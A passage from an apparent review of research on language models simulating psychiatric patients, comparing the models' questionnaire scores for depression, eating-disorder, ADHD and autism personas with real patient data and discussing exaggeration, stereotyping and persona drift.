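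| Household survey, 2005–2018 | 3.0 | +4.0 |
| Primary-care patients (estimated) | 4.6 to 5.6 | +1.4 to +2.4 |
| Volunteers in an internet panel | 6.4 | +0.6 |
| Patients starting antidepressants | 12.0 | −5.0 |

The primary-care figure is reconstructed from subgroup results because no source gives the average for all patients. Internet panels tend to attract people with more depressive symptoms, and the patients starting antidepressants needed a minimum score to enter their study. Even so, the table shows that the models' accuracy depends heavily on which group they are compared with. Someone using them to imitate an internet panel would get nearly the right average but too few people at or above the cutoff of 10. In the panel, 26% reached that score on the PHQ-9, compared with 18% of the simulated adults on the PHQ-8.

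Both versions of the personas included the same clinical instructions, so the study can't separate the effect of those instructions from how the models portray American adults in general. The models clearly overstated depression in the population the prompt asked for, but the evidence that they would do so without any clinical cues is weaker.

### Personas with a severity word

Personas that name a condition avoid part of this problem, because the prompt makes it clear that the model should portray someone who is ill. *The Average Patient* tested 17 models with such personas, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt described the model as, for example, "a person living with moderately severe depression", and included the full questionnaire with the items in random order. Each model answered the questionnaire 50 times for each severity word.

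| Severity word | Official PHQ-9 band | Median simulated total | Responses above the band, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 12 | 28–100% |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 17 | 52–100% |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | 21 | 30–100% |
| Severe | 20–27 | 25 | impossible |

For each of the first three words, the median total falls in the next band up, so a persona described as mildly depressed typically scores as moderately depressed. The comparison can't detect overstatement in severe personas, because their band extends to 27, the highest possible total.

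In a second set of runs, the prompt included a warning that questionnaires contain checks for exaggeration and an instruction not to overstate symptoms. This helped somewhat, reducing the share of responses above the band from 87% to 51% in the typical model across the first three severity words.

One could object that the models aren't exaggerating. In ordinary speech, someone "living with mild depression" has a diagnosis, and people with a diagnosis usually score at least 10 on the PHQ-9. On that reading, a total of 12 is reasonable, and the mistake is expecting "mild" to mean a score from 5 to 9.

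To test this, *The Average Patient* removed the severity word and described only the effect on the person's daily life. The mild-impact description named no condition or symptoms. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 still gave median totals of 12 and 13, and 94 to 98% of their answers were above the mild band.

This makes it less likely that the word "depression" alone raises the scores, but doesn't rule it out. The test covered only two of the 17 models. The researchers also decided for themselves what a mild impact looks like, and they didn't give the questionnaire to real people with the same difficulties, who might also have scored 12.

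Much of the problem seems to lie in translating a severity word into a number. When the prompt gave seven of the models a target total score instead of a severity word, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in the right severity band at least 99% of the time, although some of the others improved little.

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, also made a large difference. The main tests used little or no reasoning. With more, GPT-5-mini's share of totals in the right band rose from 52% to at least 98%, Kimi-K2.5's from 57% to 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 49% to 87%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only at its highest setting. The models that improved may have recalled the official bands and worked towards them. Using a label therefore doesn't have to produce scores above the stated severity, at least on a questionnaire as well known as the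 PHQ-9.

Models can at least rank severities correctly, and not only for depression. In *The threat of synthetic respondents extends to clinical mental health screening*, a commercial model answered seven psychiatric screening questionnaires as 2,106 personas with brief diagnostic descriptions. The questionnaires covered mood, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive, trauma, psychotic, neurodegenerative and eating disorders. On five of the seven, personas with the matching diagnosis scored above the clinical cutoff, and scores rose with each step in severity.

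The study is about fraud in online research, where anyone could use a chatbot to pose as a patient. Real people with these diagnoses should also score above the cutoff, so the results are not evidence that chatbots overstate symptoms.

### Milder cases

If models overstate symptoms mainly in mild cases, a study of severe patients will show little overstatement. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) could check this in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* because they based their personas on five real patients from published case reports. Each report included the patient's score on the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire (EDE-Q), which runs from 0 to 6. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a first-person account as each patient and then filled in the questionnaire, usually 50 times per patient and prompt. The prompts left out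 all the published scores.

| Patient's diagnosis | Real EDE-Q score | Simulated score, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia nervosa | 5.25 | 4.91–5.68 |
| Anorexia nervosa, binge–purge type | 4.30 | 4.86–5.97 |
| Binge-eating disorder with night eating | 3.60 | 4.52–5.76 |
| Binge-eating disorder | 3.49 | 3.98–5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08–5.37 |

The models' scores were close to the real ones for the most severe patient but far off for the mildest. Averaged over the five patients, the models overstated scores by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Llama 3.3 hardly distinguished between the patients. Its five averages lay within 0.2 points of one another, while the real scores spanned 2.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest average error, so choosing a more capable model doesn't guarantee accuracy.

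These scores come from the fullest prompts, which contained the whole case description. Haase and colleagues also tried a minimal version with only the diagnosis, age, gender, body mass index and the frequency of behaviours such as bingeing. The amount of detail accounted for 1% of the variation in scores, the patient described for 14%, and the model used for 49%. The models seem to have responded mainly to the person having an eating disorder.

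In a control test, four of the models answered as a person without an eating disorder, and their scores for eating problems clustered near the bottom of the scale. A general tendency to agree with questionnaire items therefore can't explain the high scores.

A similar tendency appears in conversation. In *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 play three patients with mild, moderate and severe depression. In 2024, 148 medical students in Germany each interviewed one of these patients by text chat for 20 minutes. Clinical experts had written a detailed script for each patient's history and symptoms, so GPT-4 was given much more than a label.

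Raters then examined 778 answers from 23 of the chats and found that GPT-4 had departed from its script in 53 of them. They looked more closely at 34 misleading answers, and 33 of these made the depression seem worse than it was in the script, especially with the mildly depressed patient. All the students who met the severely depressed patient judged the severity correctly, compared with only 48% of those who met the mildly depressed patient. Many students in the mild group recorded a loss of drive and low self-esteem, neither of which was in the script.

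The direction of these errors is striking, but the study can't show how common they are, because Holderried and colleagues picked chats in which the student had misjudged the patient. The 23 chats therefore probably contain more misleading answers than usual. The students were also beginners, and some of them didn't ask enough questions.

Three further experts read the script for the moderately depressed patient and classified the patient as severely depressed. A simulated patient who seems too ill may therefore be following an ambiguous script correctly. They largely agreed with the original classification of the mild case, so the errors there are less likely to come from the script.

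### Which symptoms the personas report

A model can get the total score right and still describe an unusual patient, so *The Average Patient* compares people with equal totals. The real answers came from eight samples in several countries. The two largest sets of depression and anxiety data cover about 42,000 and 31,000 American adults.

Real people with PHQ-9 totals in the moderate band report an average of 6.6 of the nine symptoms, while simulated people with the same totals reported 8.0. In the moderately severe band, the averages are 7.5 and 8.8. At totals of 15 to 24, at least 99% of each model's responses included all of the first eight symptoms, while only about half of real people with those totals report all eight.

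With most models, the simulated patients also reported thoughts of death or self-harm too often, in 60 to 100% of responses in that range, compared with 43% of real people. The simulated total scores were slightly higher on average, which explains a little of the difference. A trainee who practised on such patients could come to expect these thoughts in almost everyone with serious depression.

The same comparison on other questionnaires gives a more mixed picture:

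| Symptoms and real sample | Real people reporting every item | Simulated people reporting every item, by model | How many times less varied the simulated answers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, American adults | 25% | 40–86% | 3.5–11.2 |
| Depression, older patients in rural China | 22% | 31–89% | 3.2–8.2 |
| Anxiety, American adults | 45% | 71–100% | 3.9–10.7 |
| General distress, American adults | 63% | 83–100% | 2.5–10.0 |
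| Physical symptoms, British adults | 41% | 2–58% | 2.1–5.4 |
| Obsessions and compulsions, British adults | 51% | 5–98% | 2.0–4.2 |
| Post-traumatic symptoms, British adults | 74% | 81–100% | 1.5–4.3 |
| Eating-disorder attitudes, Mexican adults | 18% | 71–100% | 2.7–5.5 |

The Chinese sample helps show whether patients resemble the simulations more than survey respondents do, because the other samples consist mainly of people who were not patients. Of the Chinese patients, 2.5% reported all nine symptoms, compared with 5% of Americans with the same totals, so on this measure the patients resembled the simulations less.

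In the two exceptions, physical symptoms and obsessions, the models left out symptoms that seem untypical of the named condition. On the physical symptoms questionnaire, 21% of simulated respondents reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real people with the same totals. Simulated respondents also reported pain during intercourse and hoarding less often than real people did. This is closer to stereotyping than to exaggeration, since the models gave people more of the expected symptoms and fewer of the unexpected ones.

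The models were similarly selective with the eating-disorder personas. Haase and colleagues found that the models adjusted their answers about dieting and food rules to the patient, but rated worry about body shape and weight near the maximum regardless of how ill the patient was. Across all personas and prompts, 42% of the items on weight received the same answer in every run.

The models' answers varied little on every questionnaire for which *The Average Patient* could measure variety reliably. When two real people have the same PHQ-9 total, between 15 and 24, their answers typically differ by about 7 points when compared item by item. Two responses from GPT-4.1 differed by less than 1 point, and two from GPT-4o, the most varied model in this range, differed by 2.4. *The Average Patient* attributes this to models giving each item the answer typical of the named condition and severity.

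The simulations also combined symptoms less realistically. Among real people with the same total score, those who sleep badly also tend to be tired, and those who have trouble concentrating tend to have less trouble with low mood. Both patterns were weaker or absent in the simulations. A study that used simulated answers to identify clusters of depressive symptoms would probably find the wrong ones.

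More reasoning largely corrected the high totals, but it did not correct these problems. The four models tested with more reasoning still reported all nine depressive symptoms in 87 to 99% of their responses with totals of 15 to 24, and their answers remained at least 1.8 times less varied than real people's across the questionnaires. A correct total therefore does not show that the symptoms behind it are realistic.

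### From a group to one person

Most of these comparisons can't show how well a model would answer for one person, because each label fits many people. Keough's description of a married, low-income Hispanic woman fits thousands of women, whose real totals run from 0 to well above 10. The models gave low-income adults about 10 points on average, which would be far off for a woman who scores 1 or 18.

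Subtracting the average error would not help with this. If a researcher took 4.8 points off every score from DeepSeek-V3, the average would be about right, but hardly anyone would remain above the cutoff. People who are well and people who need treatment would still get nearly the same total.

Checking simulated patients one at a time doesn't reveal the problem either. Under the standard diagnostic criteria, depression requires either low mood or loss of interest. Keough found that 97% of simulated respondents with a total of 10 or more had at least one of these on more than half the days. If the models' answers had been shuffled among respondents with the same totals, about 90% would have met this requirement. Most of the simulated patients are therefore coherent by this rule, which means they could exist but doesn't show whether they resemble anyone in particular.

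Repeating the same prompt can also change the result. In Keough's data, two answers to an identical prompt differed by less than 2 points on average, but they fell in different severity bands about a third of the time because so many scores were near a boundary. More than half of these band changes crossed the cutoff of 10. Haase and colleagues found much steadier scores, which varied by only 2 to 4% in five of their six models, but the scores were consistently too high. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore not evidence that an answer is right for the person.

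Only the eating-disorder study compared simulations with identifiable individuals, and it included just five. The comparison used each patient's overall score, so it can't show whether the models gave that patient the right symptoms. Five people are also too few to estimate how often a model would rank two patients correctly. In four of the six models, the patient with anorexia scored higher than the patient with bulimia, although her real score was almost a point lower.

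## ADHD personas written at low, moderate and high intensity

The most detailed evidence on simulated ADHD comes from three 2026 studies by overlapping teams in Berlin. The studies' prompts describe the symptoms and how often they occur. None of the studies included people with ADHD, so human scores for comparison have to come from other research.

### From the prompt to the score

In the main study, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model was given a persona prompt, described a typical school day in the first person, and then immediately filled in the CAARS self-report. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.1 rated the description as observers, without seeing the persona prompt. The researchers ran every combination of model, intensity and prompt format 50 times, then repeated this with a workday, which produced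 4,962 usable runs in total.

These are the average scores on the ADHD Index, out of 36:

| Persona | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| High intensity, school day | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| Moderate intensity, school day | 18.0 | 16.6 |
| Low intensity, school day | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Default, "You are a student" | 18.2 | 4.4 |
| Default, "You are a working adult" | 13.9 | 2.8 |

The model had only to describe the default persona's day, but for the other three personas it also had to show how ADHD affects their attention, emotions, organisation and relationships. This included the low-intensity persona, even though its prompt describes it as generally having no such symptoms. The contradiction may explain why DeepSeek's low-intensity students averaged 8.2 on the observer form and sometimes scored above 20, while those of the other four models averaged below 0.2. But DeepSeek's low-intensity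 scores were not similarly high for the workday, so the request can't be the whole explanation.

To check the model raters, five psychologists rated 20 of the workday descriptions without knowing which persona had produced them. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), the January precursor to the main study, reports that six of the descriptions were high-intensity, six moderate, six low and two default. The psychologists' average ratings agreed closely with the models' (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.57 to 0.99, because there were so few descriptions.

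When descriptions differ that much, raters can disagree by several points and still get a high agreement score. For the high-intensity school days, Claude's ratings averaged 23.3 and GPT-5.1's averaged 18.8, yet agreement among the three model raters was 0.92. The check shows that the models can tell the intensities apart about as well as psychologists can, but it is weaker evidence that a rating of 21 is accurate to within a few points.

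The January study used seven models and covered only the workday. Its averages are close to those in the table, with self-reports of 29.0, 18.5 and 1.2 for the three intensities and 14.7 for the default persona. Many of the workday figures for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.1 are identical to the decimal in the two papers, even though the papers name different versions of the first three models. The workday results therefore probably come from the same runs rather than an independent replication, so the main study's new evidence is its school-day results.

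### Real scores on the same questionnaire

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues give one human figure for context, an average of 11.5 on the ASRS Screener among 43 clinically stable adults with ADHD. This can't be compared directly with the high-intensity persona's 30.2, which is a score on the ADHD Index. The Screener has six items worth up to 4 points each, for a maximum of 24, while the Index goes up to 36. Converting both scores to percentages (48% and 84%) doesn't solve the problem, because the questionnaires cover different things and have different answer options. Someone could score in the middle of one and near the top of the other without either score being wrong.

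Several studies of real adults have used the ADHD Index. *Selective impairment of attentional set shifting in adults with ADHD* (Luna-Rodriguez, Wendt and colleagues, 2018) used the CAARS with 38 patients at a practice in Hamburg and 39 adults without ADHD. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD) in Adulthood* (Mörstedt, Corbisiero and colleagues, 2015) collected ratings from people referred to a clinic in Basel and from their partners or parents. *Long-term Effects of Multimodal Treatment on Adult Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Symptoms* (Lam, Matthies and colleagues, 2019) reports observer ratings from a German treatment trial. For the general population, *Genetic Epidemiology of Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD Index) in Adults* (Boomsma, Saviouk and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 12,594 Dutch twins and their relatives.

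| Real people | Self-report | Rating by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg patients with ADHD, mostly on medication | 19.7 | – |
| Basel patients with ADHD, untreated | about 20.8 | about 18.4 |
| Trial participants with ADHD, before treatment | – | 20.6 |
| People referred to the Basel clinic but not diagnosed | about 13.6 | about 13.3 |
| Dutch twins and relatives | 7.6 to 8.4 | – |
| Hamburg adults without ADHD | 6.7 | – |

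The Basel figures are approximate because Mörstedt and colleagues give the average per item, which we multiplied by 12, and their version of the index may have more than 12 items. The Hamburg comparison group is slightly too healthy because the researchers excluded two people with high CAARS scores. Boomsma and colleagues write that each item runs from 0 to 4 instead of the usual 0 to 3. If that is correct, the Dutch averages would be about 6 on the usual scale.

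The high-intensity persona scores about 10 points higher than real adults with ADHD. Even the lowest of its 748 school-day self-reports, at 24, is above both patient averages. Only the moderate persona resembles a typical patient. The low-intensity persona scores about 6 points below the average Dutch adult, so it represents someone with unusually few everyday lapses in attention.

### When a high score is an overstatement

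A score of 30 from the high-intensity persona is consistent with its prompt, so it isn't an error in itself. The prompt describes symptoms that occur "frequently" or "regularly", and the top answer on the self-report, worth 3 points, is "Very much / Frequently". A model that matches its answers to the prompt's wording will choose 2 or 3 for most items and score between 24 and 36. Some real people with ADHD also score 30, which is about 1.4 standard deviations above the patient average in the Hamburg sample, where the standard deviation was 7.6.

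Using the high-intensity persona to represent students with ADHD in general would overstate their symptoms. A trainee teacher who practised only with this persona would be preparing for a student with far more symptoms than most students with ADHD have.

The moderate persona is a better test of whether models add symptoms. In its text prompt, symptoms occur "sometimes" or "occasionally", which matches the questionnaire answer "Just a little / Occasionally", worth 1 point. Choosing that answer for every item would give a total of 12. The average with this prompt was 20.4, closer to the 24 that would come from always choosing the next answer up, "Pretty much / Often". Personas with mild depression similarly tend to score in the moderate band. However, "sometimes" is vague enough that an answer worth 2 points is defensible for some items.

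The moderate score depends partly on the prompt format. The version with ratings out of 7 produced an average of 14.2, about 6 points lower than the text version. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues intended the formats to be equivalent, but only the numerical one describes "mild levels" of symptoms in a student who is "generally functional". The choice of model mattered even more, with averages from 12.1 for Gemini to 21.6 for DeepSeek, but at high intensity all five models were within 3 points of each other.

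The models also gave consistently high answers to items that the prompt doesn't cover, such as avoiding new challenges for lack of confidence. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret this as models inferring a coherent persona from a short description. It could equally mean that the models add symptoms the prompt never mentioned. A high-intensity persona that scores 30 on 12 items worth up to 3 points each can lack at most two of the symptoms. The published results give only totals, so they don't show whether the personas report visible symptoms such as fidgeting more than private ones such as inner restlessness.

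### A student with no ADHD in the prompt

The clearest sign of overstatement comes from the default persona. Neither its prompt nor the writing task mentions ADHD, yet the simulated student's self-report score averages 18.2, about 10 points above the Dutch average and only slightly below the scores of real patients. The moderate persona averages almost the same, 18.0, so the questionnaire scores don't distinguish a simulated student with moderate ADHD symptoms from one whose prompt mentions none.

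CAARS users usually convert totals to T-scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* gives 45 to 55 as the average range for adults and treats scores above 65 as clinically elevated. The default student's T-score is about 75 relative to the Dutch sample. About 7% of the Dutch adults scored above 65.

The CAARS is a questionnaire for adults, and the prompt doesn't give the student's age, so adult norms may not apply. Among the Dutch adults, scores fell by only 0.02 points per year of age, so a 20-year-old would score less than half a point higher than a 40-year-old, but this trend may not hold for schoolchildren. The default working adult is a fairer comparison, and its self-report score of 13.9 is still 5 or 6 points above the Dutch average. It is close to the score of people whom the Basel clinic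 examined for ADHD but did not diagnose.

All five models gave the default student a high self-report score, from 15.5 for DeepSeek to 21.0 for GPT-5.1. One possible reason is a tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale. The midpoint is 18 out of 36, which is also the average that random answers would produce. The models weren't answering at random, since random totals would have a standard deviation of almost 4 points and Claude's was only 1.3. But a model that reports a little of every symptom would also score near 18. The models in Keough's study reported symptoms of depression this way.

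The models' stereotypes of students, such as putting off homework and daydreaming in class, may also contribute. Consistent with this, the default persona scores 4 points higher as a student than as a working adult. Individual answers would help separate the two explanations, but the papers report only total scores.

Observers saw few ADHD symptoms in the default student. Their ratings averaged 4.4, which is lower than the self-reports of ordinary Dutch adults. The observers disagreed, however, with Claude's ratings averaging 8.5 while Gemini's and GPT-5.1's were below 3. A researcher who only read what a default persona wrote would probably find an unremarkable student, even though its questionnaire answers would suggest a likely case of ADHD.

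### Why observers see fewer symptoms

People with ADHD also tend to rate their symptoms as more severe than others do. In the Basel study, patients rated themselves about 2.4 points higher on the ADHD Index than their partners or parents rated them, while the difference was close to zero for people without a diagnosis. *Associations of Anxiety and Depression and Hypomanic Traits with Self-Informant Discrepancies* found that adults first diagnosed in adulthood also generally reported more severe symptoms than their parents reported for them. Patients and parents agreed more about hyperactivity and impulsivity than about inattention, which is harder for other people to see.

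The gap is much larger for the personas, at 9.1 points for high intensity and almost 14 for the default student. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues cite the human findings as a parallel, and the direction matches, but none of the human studies found a gap this large.

Some of the difference comes from the information the observers had. A partner or parent has known the person for years, while the model raters read an account of a single day and were told to rate only what was observable in it. Any symptom the account left out was therefore likely to get a low score, and few people would mention all 12 items of the ADHD Index when describing a day at school.

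The answer options also differ between the two forms as the researchers presented them. "Frequently" scores 3 on the self-report, but on the observer form "Often / Quite a bit" scores 2 and only "Very often / Always" scores 3. A rater who correctly concluded that a student frequently loses focus could therefore give a lower score than the student did. Across 12 items, this alone could produce a gap of several points.

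On the observer form, the high-intensity persona seems fairly realistic. It scored 21.1, close to the 20.6 that Lam and colleagues report for 419 adults about to start treatment. The comparison is limited, because raters in that trial interviewed each patient, whereas the persona was instructed to display its ADHD in writing. Still, a persona can overstate symptoms on one form and match real patients on the other, so a study that uses only one form gives an incomplete picture.

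### Symptoms that fade in conversation

A teacher practising with a simulated student talks with it and never sees its questionnaire answers. In their second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had each persona talk to a friend about the school day for nine turns, each with a message from the friend and a reply. Gemini played the friend, a sympathetic listener who asked open questions. After every third turn, the persona filled in the self-report in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the questionnaire couldn't influence what came next. Each time, the three raters scored only the latest three turns.

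In the scripted version, the persona answered nine fixed messages instead. The messages covered a long classroom explanation, group work and homework, with two follow-up questions on each.

| Persona and measure | Turns 1–3 | Turns 4–6 | Turns 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, free conversation, self-report | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.0 |
| High, free conversation, observer rating | 16.0 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| High, scripted, observer rating | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
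| Moderate, free conversation, observer rating | 12.3 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Moderate, scripted, observer rating | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.7 |

In free conversation, the high-intensity persona's observer rating falls by 4.0 points while its self-report doesn't change. By the last three turns, the high-intensity student shows about as many symptoms as the moderate one did at the start. With scripted questions, the observer rating falls by only 0.1 points. In the January study, the decline ranged from 1.6 points for Claude to 5.5 for GPT-5.1.

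One explanation is that the model drifts out of its role. Another, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues take seriously, is that later turns offer fewer occasions to show symptoms. A conversation that starts with a chaotic maths lesson may move on to weekend plans, and raters can't score restlessness that never comes up. The self-report covers every symptom each time, so its scores would stay the same. The scripted questions repeatedly bring up situations in which ADHD causes trouble, which would explain why they work. They may also make the conversation less natural and prompt the symptoms that raters are looking for.

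The prompt in the scripted condition also told the persona to respond consistently with "your ADHD symptoms", an instruction that the free conversations did not include. The steadier ratings could therefore come from the questions, the extra instruction or both.

Leins, Haase and colleagues help to separate these explanations in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026). They used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and longer conversations, with 14 persona replies. Their prompt included the instruction about ADHD symptoms, and the friend had to keep to lectures, group work and homework. The observer rating still fell, from 27.5 to 7.6 on a different CAARS scale that runs from 0 to 54. The extra instruction and a suitable topic are therefore not enough to prevent the decline, although precise questions about particular situations might still prevent it.

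Within one conversation, the simulated students' scores on this scale fall from a level typical of people with ADHD to one typical of people without it. Adding up the two sets of symptoms that Luna-Rodriguez and colleagues report gives an average of about 27 for their patients and 8 for adults without ADHD. The comparison is rough because those are self-reports and the personas' scores are observer ratings.

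Leins and colleagues also tested ways to slow the decline, though none stopped it. After the first two checks, repeating the full persona prompt during the conversation reduced the rate of decline by 35 to 38%, and a short reminder of the persona reduced it by 22 to 27%. The most effective method, which reduced the rate by 87%, used another model to compare the persona's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write specific instructions for the next reply. Those instructions were based on the same questionnaire items that the raters scored, which may have inflated the result.

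These results suggest that ratings don't fall only because the model has fewer occasions to show symptoms. When the researchers repeated the persona prompt on a fixed schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points between checks with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 between checks without one. The friend never saw the reminders, so they didn't lead directly to better questions. The second figure exaggerates the benefit of reminders because it includes the start of the conversation, where the decline is steepest. Even so, the model evidently could have shown more symptoms in the same kind of conversation but didn't do so without a reminder.

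It is harder to say whether the fading is unrealistic, because none of these studies recorded real students with ADHD telling a friend about their day. Real students might also mention fewer difficulties as the conversation went on. Leins and colleagues also didn't use human data to set the target for the corrections they tested. The most effective correction steers the persona back to its score at the first check, so if a simulated student starts out with exaggerated symptoms, the correction will preserve them.

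## How models portray autistic people in conversation and text

In the ADHD experiments, raters scored the symptoms of a simulated student chatting with a friend. In the main autism experiment, simulated students worked together and were then asked how they had got on. This experiment produced no symptom scores, but it shows what a model adds to a character when the only clue is the word "autistic".

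### A group project with one autistic student

Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, used a virtual town in which a language model plays every character. The characters, or agents, remember what has happened to them, make plans, and can start a conversation when they are near each other. In this study, four agents played college students living in the same dormitory, who had an afternoon to agree on a topic for a joint assignment and hand it in. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model.

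One student in each run was autistic. The researchers added "autistic" to that student's list of traits and a sentence such as "Ayesha Khan is autistic" to the description. The other three students knew that the student was autistic. Each of the four was the autistic student in 30 of the 120 runs, so the results don't depend on one character's gender, subject or temperament. The runs contained about 890 two-person conversations, and the autistic student took part in 443 of them. After each conversation, the model answered questions separately as each of the two students.

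| Question | Non-autistic student, about an autistic partner | Autistic student, about a non-autistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Did you have difficulties because your partner is (or isn't) autistic? | 34.9% yes | 75.5% yes |
| Did you treat your partner differently for that reason? | 77.0% yes | 38.6% yes |

The autistic students were very satisfied with how the others treated them, with an average rating of 9.2 out of 10.

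Park and colleagues also analysed the written answers from 36 of the runs. The non-autistic students checked on their autistic partner's progress, broke ideas into smaller pieces and tried to be patient. The autistic students were grateful but missed unspoken cues and became anxious or overwhelmed. Park and colleagues conclude that the model portrays autistic people as socially dependent on everyone else.

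Many of the quoted answers are guesses about what an autistic person might find hard. Ayesha "might find it challenging to navigate social cues", and Wolfgang may have trouble expressing himself if the group overwhelms him. In another answer, a messy table with papers and coffee cups could make it hard for Alex to concentrate. The model seems to draw more on general descriptions of autism than on anything that went wrong in the conversation. One would expect this if a label mainly evokes what outsiders write about a group.

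### How the questions affected the answers

The gap between 75.5% and 34.9% is harder to interpret than it looks, because the 34.9% covers only difficulties that non-autistic students reported as being "because of" autism. After the same conversations, the students also answered a question that didn't mention autism and asked whether they had encountered specific difficulties with their partner. They said yes in 58.2% of cases when the partner was autistic and 43.2% when the partner wasn't.

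Some drop is reasonable, since people can have trouble working together for other reasons. But developers train chatbots to avoid sounding prejudiced, and blaming a problem on someone's autism carries much more stigma than blaming it on someone's not being autistic. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the model avoids the more stigmatizing complaint. The neutral question would allow a fairer comparison, but Park and colleagues report only the non-autistic students' answers to it.

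The questions also encouraged reports of problems, because each one asked for details if the answer was yes. Even when both simulated students were non-autistic, they reported difficulties after 43% of their conversations about a simple assignment. The autism label raised that figure by 15 percentage points, which is probably the cleanest estimate of its effect in this experiment.

In another apparent contradiction, the non-autistic students usually said they treated their autistic partner differently, but the autistic students rated the difference in treatment at only 2.2 out of 10. The wording of the scale may explain this. Discrimination was the example given for the top of the scale, so a low rating could mean only that nobody had discriminated against them.

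Park and colleagues interpret their results using the double empathy problem, which the autistic researcher Damian Milton introduced in 2012. Milton argued that conversations between autistic and non-autistic people break down because each side misreads the other. The traditional view is that they break down because the autistic person lacks social skills. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which non-autistic people had trouble recognising autistic people's facial expressions and working out what they were thinking. A realistic simulation would therefore include misunderstandings that arise because a non-autistic student is vague or relies on hints.

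The written answers are better evidence than the percentages that the model leaves out the double empathy problem. They usually describe the autistic student as having special needs and the other students as responsible for meeting them. The percentages alone don't show this omission. Both autistic and non-autistic students report difficulties, and the non-autistic students report more of them with an autistic partner than with each other, as the double empathy problem would predict.

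It is also unclear whether any of the figures are too high, because no real students did the assignment and answered the same questions. Some autistic people might well report difficulties with non-autistic partners three-quarters of the time. Park and colleagues didn't set out to test accuracy, and they caution against applying the results from this one small model to others.

### Advice for an autistic user

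GPT-4o-mini described an autistic person from the outside when it answered as a non-autistic student, and played one when it answered as the autistic student. A model that makes crude assumptions about autistic people in the first task could still do the second reasonably well, or the reverse.

The largest study of autism stereotypes in language models examines only the models' assumptions about autistic people. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 pieces of advice from six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They started with 12 documented stereotypes, such as the ideas that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, unemotional or unusually honest. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two options and had the models produce 120 variations. One dilemma is whether to join colleagues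 for drinks after a tiring day or go home and rest.

The models answered each dilemma with and without a statement that the user was autistic. To measure the change, Wohn and colleagues took the share of answers recommending a given option under each condition:

gap = difference between the two shares / larger of the two shares

Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining a social invitation 15.5% of the time when the user didn't mention autism and 74.4% when they did. The difference is 58.9 points, which gives a gap of 0.79 when divided by the higher rate.

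| Dilemma | Advice that became more common | Models with a significant change | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social invitation | Decline it | 6 of 6 | 0.79 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| A familiar choice or a new one | Keep to the familiar | 6 of 6 | 0.73 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Going on a date | Stay at home | 5 of 6 | 0.40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Confronting someone | Avoid it | 5 of 6 | 0.20 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

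Other stereotypes had little influence. Mentioning autism hardly changed the advice in dilemmas about intelligence, meanness or honesty.

Wohn and colleagues tested whether the models assume an autistic user is introverted, set in their ways and uninterested in romance. They had the user state the trait directly, as in "I have poor social skills", or state its opposite. If a model treats "I am autistic" as another way of saying "I am introverted", both statements should have their largest effects on the same dilemmas. This was partly true for social invitations, where the correlation between the two effects was 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But averaged over all 12 stereotypes, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model, and the two effects were not strongly aligned for dates and confrontations. The models may simply have responded more cautiously to anyone who mentioned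 autism.

The 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such caution was a fault. One was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, because this kind of advice could do real harm. Another was glad not to be pushed towards burnout. A simulated respondent's questionnaire answers can be compared with a real person's, but there is no correct answer to compare advice with.

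The advice study therefore can't show that simulated autistic people have too many symptoms. It does suggest that if the same associations influence a persona, its scores should be too high on the parts of the AQ that cover social skill and switching attention. Wohn and colleagues didn't give the models any questionnaires, so they didn't test this.

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Keywords*, come closer to testing whether a model can adopt an autistic person's point of view. They asked four small models to decide whether each of 2,121 sentences was prejudiced against autistic people. Some prompts described the model as an annotator with a very high AQ score, and others included judgements by human annotators with high scores. Neither type of prompt brought the models' decisions much closer to those of human annotators.

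The models mostly reacted to individual words. They often flagged "aspie", an informal and now disputed word for an autistic person, even when writers used it about themselves. Yet they accepted descriptions of autism as a deficit or an illness, which the human annotators had marked as prejudiced, even when given 58 examples of such judgements. An autistic persona built on one of these models could have a realistic AQ score and still talk about autism as an outsider would.

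### Flattering portrayals

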